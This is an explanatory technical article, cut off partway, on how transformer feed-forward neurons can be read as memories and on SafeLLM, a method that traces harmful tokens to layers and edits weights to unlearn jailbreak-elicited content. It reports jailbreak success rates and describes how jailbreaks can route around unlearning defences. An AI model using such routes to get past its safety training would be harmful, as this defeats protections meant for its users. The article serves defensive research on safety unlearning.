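# Tracing harmful content to feed-forward neurons in transformers, and how far knowledge can be localised

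## What does a feed-forward layer do, and in what sense could it store content?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text, some of it harmful, and the finished models can produce harmful text too, sometimes because a user has found wording (a "jailbreak") that gets round the safety training. Some proposed remedies look for the parts of the network that produced the harmful words and change only those parts. *SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, traces harmful words to the network's feed-forward layers and then alters the weights there so that the model loses the content. This approach assumes that particular content is stored in particular places, an idea that comes largely from research treating the feed-forward layer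 as a kind of memory.

### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2). This vector is the starting value of a running sum, kept separately for each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer takes the current sum as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. No layer overwrites the sum, so a layer can remove information only by adding its negative.

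At the end of the network, the model computes the dot product of the final vector at a position with each token's output vector. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Two kinds of layer alternate along the way. Attention moves information between positions. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", it is attention that brings anything about the Space Needle to the position of the word "of", where the model has to predict the next token. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, and information about the neighbouring words reaches it only if attention has already added that information to the vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing parts of models, write one block of the network as follows, leaving out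 a normalisation step:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FF}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Feed-forward layers contain most of a typical model's parameters. In a classic block with a residual stream of width $d$, attention has $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward layer has $8d^2$, or two-thirds of the block's total.

### The layer as a sum over neurons

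A classic feed-forward layer consists of two weight matrices, $K$ and $V$, with a simple nonlinear function $f$ between them. Ignoring small constant terms,

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

The sum runs over the layer's neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which is its row of the first matrix, and a value vector $v_i$, which is its row of the second. The layer takes the dot product of the input with each key vector and passes the result through $f$, which in many older models is ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. This gives the neuron's activation, $m_i$. The layer then multiplies $v_i` by $m_i$ and adds the product to the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, so for each token it computes 36,864 of these products, most of them small.

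A neuron's value vector is the same for every input, and only the amount added to the layer's output changes. Because that output is a plain sum, anyone with access to the weights can isolate a single neuron's term and see what it added, and tracing methods depend on this.

Current models use a slightly different layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the first matrix with two, whose outputs the layer multiplies together:

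$$m_i = \text{Swish}(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is a gate vector, and Swish is a smooth function that behaves much like ReLU. The gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the model the same size. The gated versions predicted text better, but Shazeer doesn't explain why and attributes their success to "divine benevolence". Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen models use the Swish version, and Gemma uses a close variant.

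The output of a gated layer is still a sum of activations times value vectors, so the decomposition still holds. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that two directions in the input now jointly determine whether a neuron fires, and that its activation can be strongly negative. A ReLU neuron can only add its value vector to the residual stream, whereas a gated neuron adds it in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of $k_i$ and $v_i$ together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's value vector is therefore arbitrary, and the neuron may mostly suppress the words that the vector seems to promote.

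Papers also differ in which vector they call the "key". *MemoryLLM* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for the vector outside the Swish function and treats the gate as a reweighting of the keys. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the vector inside the function. The layer's output is the same either way, but a finding about "keys" in one paper may concern what the other calls gates.

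### The memory reading

The words "key" and "value" come from computer memories that match a query against a list of keys and return the values that go with the best matches. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already pointed out the feed-forward layer's resemblance to such a memory in 2017. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compares the formula for an earlier design called a neural memory, $\text{softmax}(xK^\top)V$, with the formula for the feed-forward layer, $f(xK^\top)V$. The softmax makes the coefficients add up to one, so one entry's coefficient can grow only if others shrink. ReLU doesn't impose this constraint, so hundreds of entries can respond at once.

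The likeness between the two equations doesn't show what the entries contain, or whether they contain anything a person would recognise. To find out, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, already trained on Wikipedia text, and picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes that activated it most strongly. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns in at least three of the 25, described them, and marked each as shallow (a recurring word or phrase) or semantic (a recurring topic).

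The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. The patterns in layers 1 to 9 were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron in the first layer responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards the patterns were more often semantic, such as text about television shows or phrases ending partway through a range of times. A mechanical check on 1,600 neurons supported this. Deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was weaker in the upper layers, where the exact final word matters less.

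The perfect score of 160 out of 160 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a pattern needed to appear in only three of 25 prefixes and one student judged each neuron. The prefixes were also those that activated each neuron most strongly, so they show little about what it does at moderate activations, which make up most of its activity.

Ye and colleagues repeated the exercise on newer, gated models with a stricter criterion and found patterns in far fewer neurons. They sampled 50 neurons from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and collected the ten texts that activated each one most. One annotator, who was also an author, judged whether each set of texts had a clear pattern, without knowing where the set came from. The annotator found a surface pattern for 6 neurons, a conceptual one for 8 and none for 36. The two studies differ in model, text and criterion, so the drop from 100% to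 28% does not measure a change in the neurons. The same annotator also found no clear pattern for 35 of 50 features from sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative that uses separate networks to re-express a model's internal vectors as a larger set of features.

In their automatic test, a language model wrote a description of what activates a neuron, then used that description to predict whether the neuron would fire on new text. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B scored 0.71, while neurons in a network of the same design with random, untrained weights scored 0.68. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.75 and 0.66. Both differences are smaller than the reported margins of about ±0.25. Presumably even neurons with random weights respond consistently to certain tokens, which makes their behaviour easy to describe. Whatever the reason, a clear description of when a neuron fires is weak evidence that training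 stored something in it.

Jaiswal and colleagues object to the memory reading on different grounds. By the time a vector reaches a middle layer of the network, it blends the original token with everything that earlier layers have added, so matching a key vector to a stretch of input text is guesswork. They trained models of up to a billion parameters in which each feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding. In those models the memory is literal, because the layer's output for each of the 128,000 tokens can be computed in advance and stored in a table. Tokens of similar kinds, such as names or punctuation marks, activated similar neurons. But the design performed worse than an ordinary transformer, and to close the gap Jaiswal and colleagues had to give part of the feed-forward weights access to context again. Ordinary feed-forward layers evidently do work that a lookup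 by token cannot. The memory reading remains influential, and *More Than Memory* (2026) lists several recent architectures that build explicit memory modules based on it.

### Reading value vectors as lists of words

A value vector has the same width as the residual stream, so nothing prevents a researcher from treating it as if it were the final vector and asking which tokens it favours. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, work out what this means. Let $e_w$ be the output vector of token $w$. Adding the term $m_i v_i$ to the residual stream $x$ changes the token's probability, before rescaling, like this:

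$$p(w) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i)$$

The neuron's direct contribution to token $w$ is the product $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$. A positive product raises the token's probability relative to a token whose product is zero, and a negative product lowers it. The factor $e_w \cdot v_i$ does not depend on the input, so one can rank the whole vocabulary by it once and inspect the top tokens. For one value vector in GPT-2, these include "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The activation $m_i$ scales the values in this ranking for each input.

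The direct contribution leaves out the effects of later layers, which may amplify, cancel or transform the change to the residual stream. Relying on it also requires assuming that a vector in layer 3 "means" the same as it would at the output, an assumption the 2020 paper itself calls naive.

To test the lists, annotators looked at the top 30 tokens of 160 value vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and searched for concepts shared by at least four tokens. They could assign 55.1% of the tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model, against 22.7% for random vectors with matching statistics, and 37% against 16% in GPT-2. The lists therefore carry real information, but people also find concepts in random vectors, and most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept. Geva and colleagues think the figures are too low, since annotators had no context and each vector took them eight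 and a half minutes. They also used the lists to choose ten value vectors in GPT-2, and reduced its toxic output by strengthening them.

If neurons were entries in a memory, each neuron's value should correspond to its key, so a neuron that fires on "in large" should promote "part". The 2020 paper tested this by comparing each value vector's top token with the word that followed the prefix that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but thousands of times better than chance with a vocabulary of about 270,000 words.

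Single neurons rarely determine a layer's prediction, either. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active, and the layer sums their value vectors. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. When a neuron did agree with its layer, the word was usually a common one such as "the" or "of". These results are a problem for any method that attributes a harmful word to one neuron, though they do not rule out attributing it to a group.

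### Three meanings of "stored here"

When a paper reports that a model stores some content in certain neurons, it may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest sense in which a feed-forward layer could store X is that its neurons fire on X. Geva's annotators gathered evidence of this sort. Collecting it takes only a set of texts and a record of the activations. But Zhang and colleagues warn that strong activation does not guarantee that a component matters to the output, because a later layer may cancel what it added.

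A stronger claim is that switching the neurons off removes X. Researchers test this by ablation, which means setting the neurons' activations to zero or another fixed value, such as their average, then running the model again and measuring how far the probability of the word in question falls. Testing every neuron of the smallest GPT-2 this way on one prompt would take 36,864 separate runs, so many methods, including the one behind so-called knowledge neurons, estimate the effect from gradients instead. Ablation can miss neurons that produce X, because if two groups can each produce it alone, removing either one changes nothing. It can also wrongly single out a neuron that supports all fluent English, since removing that neuron destroys X along with everything else.

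The claim that matters most for deleting content is that the weights of these neurons are the ones training changed to learn X. In ordinary training, each batch of text nudges almost every weight in the model, so there is usually no clear ground truth to check a method against. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) created one by choosing a random 10% of a model's value vectors, freezing every other weight, and training the model on new material. Whatever it learned from that material had to be in the chosen vectors. They acknowledge that this setup is artificial, since nobody trains a real model this way.

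A neuron can respond to the subject of a fact, or be needed to output the fact, without storing it. Suppose that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". One neuron fires on every mention of France, but its value vector only promotes capitalised words, and the model still answers "Paris" without it. Another, near the top of the network, is indispensable for "Paris", but also for "Rome" and "Madrid", because it passes on whichever city the earlier layers have selected. The link between France and Paris could be spread over a few hundred neurons in the lower layers, none of which stands out on any test. Scoring neurons by activation would pick the first neuron and ablation would pick the second, but editing either would leave that link unchanged.

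All three claims concern parts of the model. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* tries to trace an output to the training documents that led the model to produce it, which is a different task from tracing the output to those parts.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen content and keeps the rest. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else. The ideal result is the model that one would have got by training on the retain set alone, and an unlearning method should come as close to it as possible at a fraction of the cost. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, put this as a minimisation, where $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model and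 $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p}\, D(p, p^*)$$

Retraining a large model for comparison is rarely feasible, so in practice researchers only require that the model no longer reproduce the forget set and do as well as before on other things. They can still use the exact definition on small benchmarks. The widely used TOFU benchmark, for example, contains 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, and Lee and colleagues use 10% of them as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. Harmful content is harder to separate, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned to write threats, and much of what goes into a dangerous answer is ordinary chemistry or English that belongs in the retain set.

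Ren and colleagues also distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to suppress it, which keep it out of the output but leave it in the weights. They classify methods that locate the relevant parameters and then prune them as suppression. Li and colleagues also locate parameters before editing them, but describe the result of SafeLLM as "targeted and irreversible forgetting". That description is accurate only if the weights that the tracing step identifies contain the harmful content, rather than just transmitting it to the output.

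## How is a harmful word traced to feed-forward activations and then suppressed?

After the model has written a response, SafeLLM scores it for harm. If the score is too high, SafeLLM picks one token from the response, looks for the feed-forward layer that contributed most to producing it, and changes that layer's value vectors to make the token unlikely. Li and colleagues tested this on three open models released between 2021 and 2023: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-J-6B. Each step relies on a single choice from the step before, so choosing the wrong token or layer leads to a wrong edit to the weights.

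### Scoring the response

Two detectors judge the response. An external classifier gives a probability $P_{\text{toxic}}$ that the text is harmful. The model also judges its own text: it answers a multiple-choice question about whether the response is harmful, and its probability for "harmful" is $P_{\text{LLM}}$. The toxicity score is a weighted average of the two,

$$f = \alpha P_{\text{toxic}} + (1-\alpha)P_{\text{LLM}},$$

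and tracing begins only if $f$ exceeds a threshold.

Li and colleagues let the weight $\alpha$ vary, setting it to $P_{\text{toxic}}/(P_{\text{toxic}}+P_{\text{LLM}})$ apart from a tiny constant. Substituting this into the score gives

$$f = \frac{P_{\text{toxic}}^2 + P_{\text{LLM}}^2}{P_{\text{toxic}} + P_{\text{LLM}}}.$$

If one detector gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the combined score is 0.82, where a plain average would give 0.5. The formula gives more weight to the detector with the higher score. Li and colleagues describe this as weighting by confidence, but a detector that rates the text as almost certainly harmless gets almost no weight. In their comparison, jailbreaks succeeded 6.3% of the time with the varying weight and 6.8% with $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5. The varying weight had a false-positive rate of 3.5%, slightly worse than the 3.2% for $\alpha$ fixed at 0.75, although they report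 that it beat every fixed weight on both measures.

### Choosing the token

To see how much a token $w$ adds to the harm, Li and colleagues delete it and score the response again:

$$\Delta f(w) = f(\text{response}) - f(\text{response without } w).$$

This is a sensible way to look for the words that make a response harmful, but it can miss repeated words. If a response names a poison three times, removing one mention leaves the response harmful, so each mention scores close to zero.

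Oddly, the removal score is not used to choose the target token. The paper's formula and its step-by-step algorithm both rank tokens by direct contribution instead, the product $m_i\,(v_i \cdot e_w)$ from Geva and colleagues. This product does not measure harm. Once the detector has flagged the response as a whole, any token that the feed-forward neurons promote strongly enough could become the target, even a word like "the".

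The notation is also ambiguous. The subscript $i$ stands for a token in one place and a neuron in another, so it isn't clear whether a token's contribution comes from one neuron, one layer or a sum over the network. The product measures an effect on the prediction only if the token's "embedding" means its output vector. GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token's input and output, but Llama 2 and GPT-J use separate ones.

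Li and colleagues then multiply the direct contribution by another factor and choose the token with the largest product. In the main text this factor is an undefined quantity $P_{\log}$, meant to account for how often the model generates the token. In the algorithm it is $\log P(w)$. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so multiplying by it reverses the ranking. Take two tokens that each have probability 0.5, with direct contributions of 3 and 1. Since $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, the products are −2.08 and −0.69, and the token with the weaker contribution is chosen. A third token with the same probability that the neurons push against, with a contribution of −1, would score +0.69 and rank above both. Tokens that the model was almost certain to write also rank high, because the logarithm of their probability is close to zero.

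This may only be a misprint. Both versions would favour strongly promoted tokens, but using $-\log P$ would favour surprising ones, while using $P$ would favour likely ones. The two would often pick different tokens, and Li and colleagues do not say which one produced their results.

### What the direct contribution measures

Suppose that a model is choosing between two tokens. One is the token under investigation, and the other has a fixed score of 0 before the softmax. Only two neurons affect the first token:

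| | Activation | Value vector · token vector | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Neuron B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The token's score is 3 + 1 = 4, and its probability is $e^4/(e^4+1) \approx 0.982$. Neuron A ranks first because its activation is four times B's, even though B's value vector points more strongly towards the token.

Switching neurons off confirms the ranking in this tiny model. Removing A reduces the score to 1 and the probability to 0.731, while removing B reduces them only to 3 and 0.953. A's contribution is three times B's, but removing it lowers the probability more than eight times as much, because the softmax flattens out near 1. For the same reason, the separate effects on probability don't add up. The two drops total 0.28, but removing both neurons lowers the probability by 0.48, to 0.5. Direct contributions are additive in scores and can't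 be read as shares of a probability.

The ranking is correct here because nothing happens between the neurons and the output. Real models usually have more layers above. Suppose a later neuron responds to A's output by lowering the token's score by 2.5, to 1.5. Switching off A removes both its own 3 and the later −2.5, so the score falls by only 0.5, while switching off B still lowers it by 1. B now matters more, even though A has the larger direct contribution. Later layers can also compensate for a removed part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this self-repair and measures it as the gap between the change in the final score and the change in the removed part's direct effect. In the original example, if later layers add 2 when A is switched off, the score falls by 1 instead of 3.

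Normalisation is another complication, because the model rescales the final vector according to its overall size before making a prediction. If this halves everything, A contributes 1.5 and B contributes 0.5, and the token's probability is 0.881. Halving both doesn't change their order, but SafeLLM compares tokens at different positions in the response, and each position has its own scaling. Geva and colleagues checked whether normalising value vectors changes the words they seem to promote, and found that the lists of the top 30 tokens before and after overlapped by 64.5% on average, against roughly zero for random vectors. This supports reading a value vector as a list of words, but it doesn't put contributions at different positions on the same scale.

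The direct contribution also leaves out attention. Geva and colleagues left the interaction between attention and feed-forward layers to future work. A neuron that fires several words earlier can be responsible for a harmful token if attention carries its output forward, but the score covers only neurons at the position where the model makes the prediction. An attention layer's own output might also promote the token more than any neuron does.

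For unlearning, it matters most whether the neuron is just as active on harmless text. Suppose the token is "counterfeit". Neuron A might have an activation of 2 both in instructions for forging banknotes and in a newspaper report about a forger's trial. Its direct contribution would be 3 in both, so the score would not show what makes the instructions dangerous. Finding that out requires computing the score on harmless text as well and comparing the two. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, do this with a different score for the same kind of layer. They subtract each connection's score on ordinary text from its score on jailbreaks, and edit only connections that score high on jailbreaks and low on ordinary text. SafeLLM does no such subtraction in its tracing step, and protects harmless text only later, when it computes the edit.

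### Choosing the layer

With a target token in hand, SafeLLM looks for the layer most responsible for it. It sets the output of one feed-forward layer to zero, runs the model again on the text before the token, and records how far the token's probability falls. After doing this for every layer, it selects the one with the largest drop:

$$\ell_0 = \arg\max_\ell \left(P_{\text{original}}(w) - P_{\text{layer } \ell \text{ zeroed}}(w)\right).$$

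Ablating each layer in turn takes 32 extra runs per token for Llama-2-7B. It captures effects that pass through later layers and attention, which the direct contribution misses. But it can still select a layer that every word depends on. Suppose zeroing layer 1 cuts the probability of "counterfeit" from 0.35 to nearly zero but also turns all other text into gibberish, while zeroing layer 6 cuts it to 0.10 and leaves other text unaffected. The rule selects layer 1 because the drop is larger. Measuring the drop for harmless words too would reveal the difference, but the procedure doesn't include this step.

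Li and colleagues do not report which layers the ablation selected. Their two other analyses of where GPT-J produces harmful words give different locations.

Li and colleagues compute every neuron's direct contribution to each of 2,000 harmful words and record the largest, smallest and average value in each layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the largest value rises sharply in layers 5 to 8 and the smallest turns strongly negative beyond layer 22. They conclude that a few influential neurons in layers 5 to 8 drive harmful words and that the deeper layers may suppress them. But Geva and colleagues had already found much the same pattern in ordinary Wikipedia text. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the largest contributions to the leading candidate word peaked in layers 3 to 5, and strongly negative ones appeared in the last two layers. They traced the extreme values to under 2% of the value vectors,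 which promote very common or very rare tokens and are mostly active when the next word is easy to guess. The models and exact measurements differ, but without the same layer-by-layer values for harmless words in GPT-J, there is little reason to connect layers 5 to 8 with harm.

The other analysis singles out layers 1 and 2. Li and colleagues divide the length of each layer's whole output vector by the sum of these lengths over all layers. This formula no longer includes the harmful word's output vector, so a layer's share depends only on how long its vector is, not on whether it points towards the word. The two analyses don't really contradict each other, because the first measures how strongly single neurons push towards a word and the second measures how much a layer writes in total. A separate ablation determines where the edit goes.

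### Computing the edit

The edit adapts MEMIT, a method that *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced for inserting thousands of facts into a model at once. Let $k$ be the list of activations of all the neurons in a layer at one token position, and let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are their value vectors. The layer's output is then $Wk$, the same sum of activations times value vectors as before. Meng and colleagues call $k$ a "key", but "activation pattern" is a clearer name because a single neuron's key vector is a different object, which belongs to the weights.

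Collect the activation patterns from harmful text as the columns of a matrix $K_s$ and those from benign text as the columns of $K_c$. Let $V$ contain the outputs that the layer should give for the harmful patterns from now on. SafeLLM looks for a change $\Delta$ to the value vectors that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_s - V\|^2 + \lambda\|\Delta K_c\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. The first term is small when the harmful patterns produce the new outputs. The second is small when the benign patterns produce nearly the same outputs as before, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

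Write $E = V - WK_s$ for the gap between the desired and the current outputs. The first term becomes $\|\Delta K_s - E\|^2$. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero:

$$2(\Delta K_s - E)K_s^\top + 2\lambda\,\Delta K_cK_c^\top = 0.$$

Gathering the terms that contain $\Delta$ gives

$$\Delta\,(K_sK_s^\top + \lambda K_cK_c^\top) = EK_s^\top,$$

and multiplying by the inverse of the bracket gives the update:

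$$\Delta = EK_s^\top\,(K_sK_s^\top + \lambda K_cK_c^\top)^{-1}.$$

A single calculation therefore replaces a whole training run. MEMIT uses a formula of the same form, estimating the benign term from a large random sample of activation patterns and typically setting $\lambda$ to 15,000. The sample must be large because the inverse exists only if the patterns together cover every direction, and a layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes MEMIT's objective as a combination of preservation and memorisation. SafeLLM uses the memorisation part to map the harmful patterns to a different output.

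The two neurons from before show what the formula does. Treat them as the whole layer and follow only the target token's score. The harmful activation pattern is (2, 0.5), the value-vector products are (1.5, 2), and the score is 4. Suppose that the desired score is 0, and that the benign sample contains one pattern, (2, 0), from harmless text in which A fires just as hard and B is silent. For any positive $\lambda$, the update works out as

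$$\Delta = (0, -8).$$

A's product stays at 1.5, and B's changes from 2 to −6. The score on the harmful text is now 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, as intended, and the score on the benign text is still 3. The edit leaves A, the top-ranked neuron, unchanged because changing it would disturb harmless text. A still promotes the harmful token, but B now cancels that effect on the harmful text.

The update formula does not use the tracing step's ranking of neurons. SafeLLM uses direct contribution to select the token and ablation to select the layer, but the update can change every value vector in that layer, by amounts that depend on the activation patterns. The neurons it changes most may therefore be the ones that happen to be inactive on the benign sample, although Li and colleagues describe the method as neutralising the structures responsible for harmful text.

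If the harmless text produces the same pattern as the harmful text, (2, 0.5), no edit to this layer can separate them. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise lowers the token's score from 4 to 2 on both.

The choice of $V$ also matters, because it determines what the model does instead of producing the harmful word, but Li and colleagues never define it clearly. They describe the first term as encouraging the model to forget the value vectors $V_m$ associated with the harmful patterns. If $V_m$ were what the layer already produces for those patterns, the gap $E$ would be zero and so would the update. $V_m$ must therefore be a replacement of some kind, perhaps a vector of zeros or the output that goes with a refusal. Meng and colleagues insert facts, so they have a natural target. They adjust the vector at the last edited layer by gradient descent until the model predicts the new fact, then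 spread the required change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). A method for forgetting has no new fact from which to derive a target.

### The bound on benign text

Since a good value of $\lambda$ is hard to guess, Li and colleagues replace the penalty with a cap:

$$\|\Delta K_c\| \le \theta\,\|K_c\|.$$

When the cap restricts the solution, the penalised problem gives the same $\Delta$ for some $\lambda$, and a tighter cap corresponds to a larger $\lambda$. The cap has the advantage of limiting the disturbance to the benign sample directly.

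The cap is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. It compares the change in the layer's *output* with the size of the *activations*, so $\theta = 0.2$ doesn't mean that outputs change by at most 20%. It also applies to the sample as a whole, so an unusual benign pattern can change a lot if the others hardly change. Text outside the sample is protected only to the extent that it resembles text inside it. A small change in one layer's output can also grow as it passes through later layers.

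On Vicuna, jailbreaks succeeded 18.4% of the time with a cap of $\theta = 0.1$, 3.1% with 0.2 and 1.3% with 0.5, but at 0.5 the model's win rate on VicunaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 80.0% to 54.6%. Li and colleagues preferred a cap that adapts to the case. To set it, they solve the problem without any cap, measure how much that solution disturbs the benign patterns, and multiply the result by a factor between 1.05 and 1.5. A cap looser than the uncapped solution needs should have no effect, so all the factors should produce the same model. However, the success rate was 13.2% for a factor of 1.05 and 2.2% for 1.1. This may be because they compute the starting value from squared sizes, whereas the cap compares unsquared ones.

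It's also unclear how many layers they edited. The algorithm changes only one, which the text presents as an advantage, but a later paragraph describes a "multi-layer unlearning strategy" without giving a number.

### Results against other defences

Li and colleagues built their forget set from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests, and attacked the models with prompts from four families of jailbreak. On the AdvBench requests, SafeLLM reduced jailbreak success on Vicuna from 84.1% to 4.2%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give approved responses, reduced it to 57.1%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer good answers over bad ones, reduced it to 6.2%. SafeLLM also had lower rates than DPO on Llama-2 (5.1% against 8.8%) and GPT-J (5.1% against 12.7%).

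Li and colleagues' comparison on new requests is more informative and includes three earlier unlearning methods. *Eraser* (2024) unlearns answers to harmful requests while training the model to keep its general knowledge and refusals. Safe Unlearning, introduced in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), makes harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, and trains on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's other behaviour. Constrained Knowledge Unlearning (CKU), introduced in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), scores neurons by their importance to ordinary tasks, freezes the most important ones and trains the others to make harmful answers less likely. The figures below are the percentages of jailbreak attempts that succeeded on two sets of new questions.

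| Model and question set | No defence | DPO | Eraser | Safe Unlearning | CKU | SafeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, StrongReject | 79.7 | 21.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 | **6.2** |
| Vicuna-7B, GPTfuzzer | 72.0 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 6.7 | **6.1** | 6.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, StrongReject | 84.1 | 24.5 | 8.1 | **6.9** | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, GPTfuzzer | 78.3 | 12.7 | 8.2 | **6.7** | 7.4 | **6.7** |
| GPT-J-6B, StrongReject | 90.0 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 | **6.8** |
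| GPT-J-6B, GPTfuzzer | 76.2 | 14.6 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 6.1 | **5.7** |

SafeLLM clearly beats DPO, but its lead over the unlearning methods is much less secure. CKU did better on one Vicuna set, and Safe Unlearning did better on one Llama-2 set and tied on the other, although Li and colleagues write that SafeLLM consistently has the lowest rate. Most of the gaps between the best methods are tiny. Even if each percentage were based on all 8,800 test queries, two equally good methods could easily differ by 0.7 points by chance, and Li and colleagues report no margins of error. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. For example, the same Vicuna setting has a rate of 4.2% in the main results but 2.2% in the test of the cap, with identical scores for general ability in both.

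SafeLLM preserved general ability fairly well. Its accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks stayed within 0.1 points of the original models' accuracy. On VicunaEval, DPO kept more of the original quality than SafeLLM did for Vicuna (80.1% against 77.3%) and Llama-2 (85.4% against 82.7%).

By Li and colleagues' own figures, SafeLLM performs hardly any better than the other unlearning methods, which bears on whether tracing is worthwhile. Eraser and Safe Unlearning update the whole model without locating anything. CKU scores neurons to find useful ones to protect, but doesn't look for harmful ones. If SafeLLM's tracing found where a model keeps harmful content, one would expect SafeLLM to have a clear advantage over these methods.

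A direct test of tracing would apply the same update to a different target, such as a randomly chosen layer or a randomly chosen token from the same response, and check whether jailbreak success falls just as far. Li and colleagues varied only the detector weight and the cap, so their results can't separate the effect of tracing from the effect of the edit. Li, Shi and colleagues came somewhat closer with CKU, training Llama-2-7B four layers at a time. Jailbreak success first fell and then rose again as they moved deeper into the network. Training layers 8 to 12 preserved general ability best. It reduced accuracy by about 0.15% and made the model more than four times safer. But they found those layers by trying each group in turn, without tracing any harmful output.

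All these success rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. Wang and colleagues retested the three earlier unlearning methods, though not SafeLLM, against 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six attack methods. On Llama-2-7B, unlearning reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to between 8.2% and 14.8%. On Llama-3-8B it barely helped, lowering the rate from 16.4% to between 14.1% and 15.9%. In a model treated with Eraser, they also found that the middle-layer parameters most active during successful jailbreaks overlapped little with those most active during plain harmful requests. The jailbreaks apparently reached the harmful answer by a route that the unlearning had left intact. SafeLLM edits one layer based on the activation patterns it has collected, so a jailbreak that produces a different pattern might evade it in the same way.

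### Is the forgetting irreversible?

Li and colleagues base their claim of irreversible forgetting on a second round of the same kinds of jailbreaks after unlearning, which succeeded about as rarely as the first (5.8% and 6.2% on Vicuna, for example). This shows that the effect is stable under similar prompts, but not that the content is gone, because nobody tried to bring it back by other means. Li and colleagues did not run the usual relearning test, in which one trains the edited model briefly on other data and checks whether the old answers return.

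The form of the edit gives some reason for doubt. It adds a correction to the value vectors of the chosen layer and leaves the key vectors, attention weights and unselected layers unchanged. If the harmful matrix $K_s$ has a single column, the correction has rank one, so it can shift the layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the activations. In the two-neuron example, neuron A still promoted the harmful token at full strength after the edit, so later training could undo the suppression just by weakening the correction that offsets it.

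More evidence comes from perplexity, which Li and colleagues use to measure how completely a model has forgotten. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

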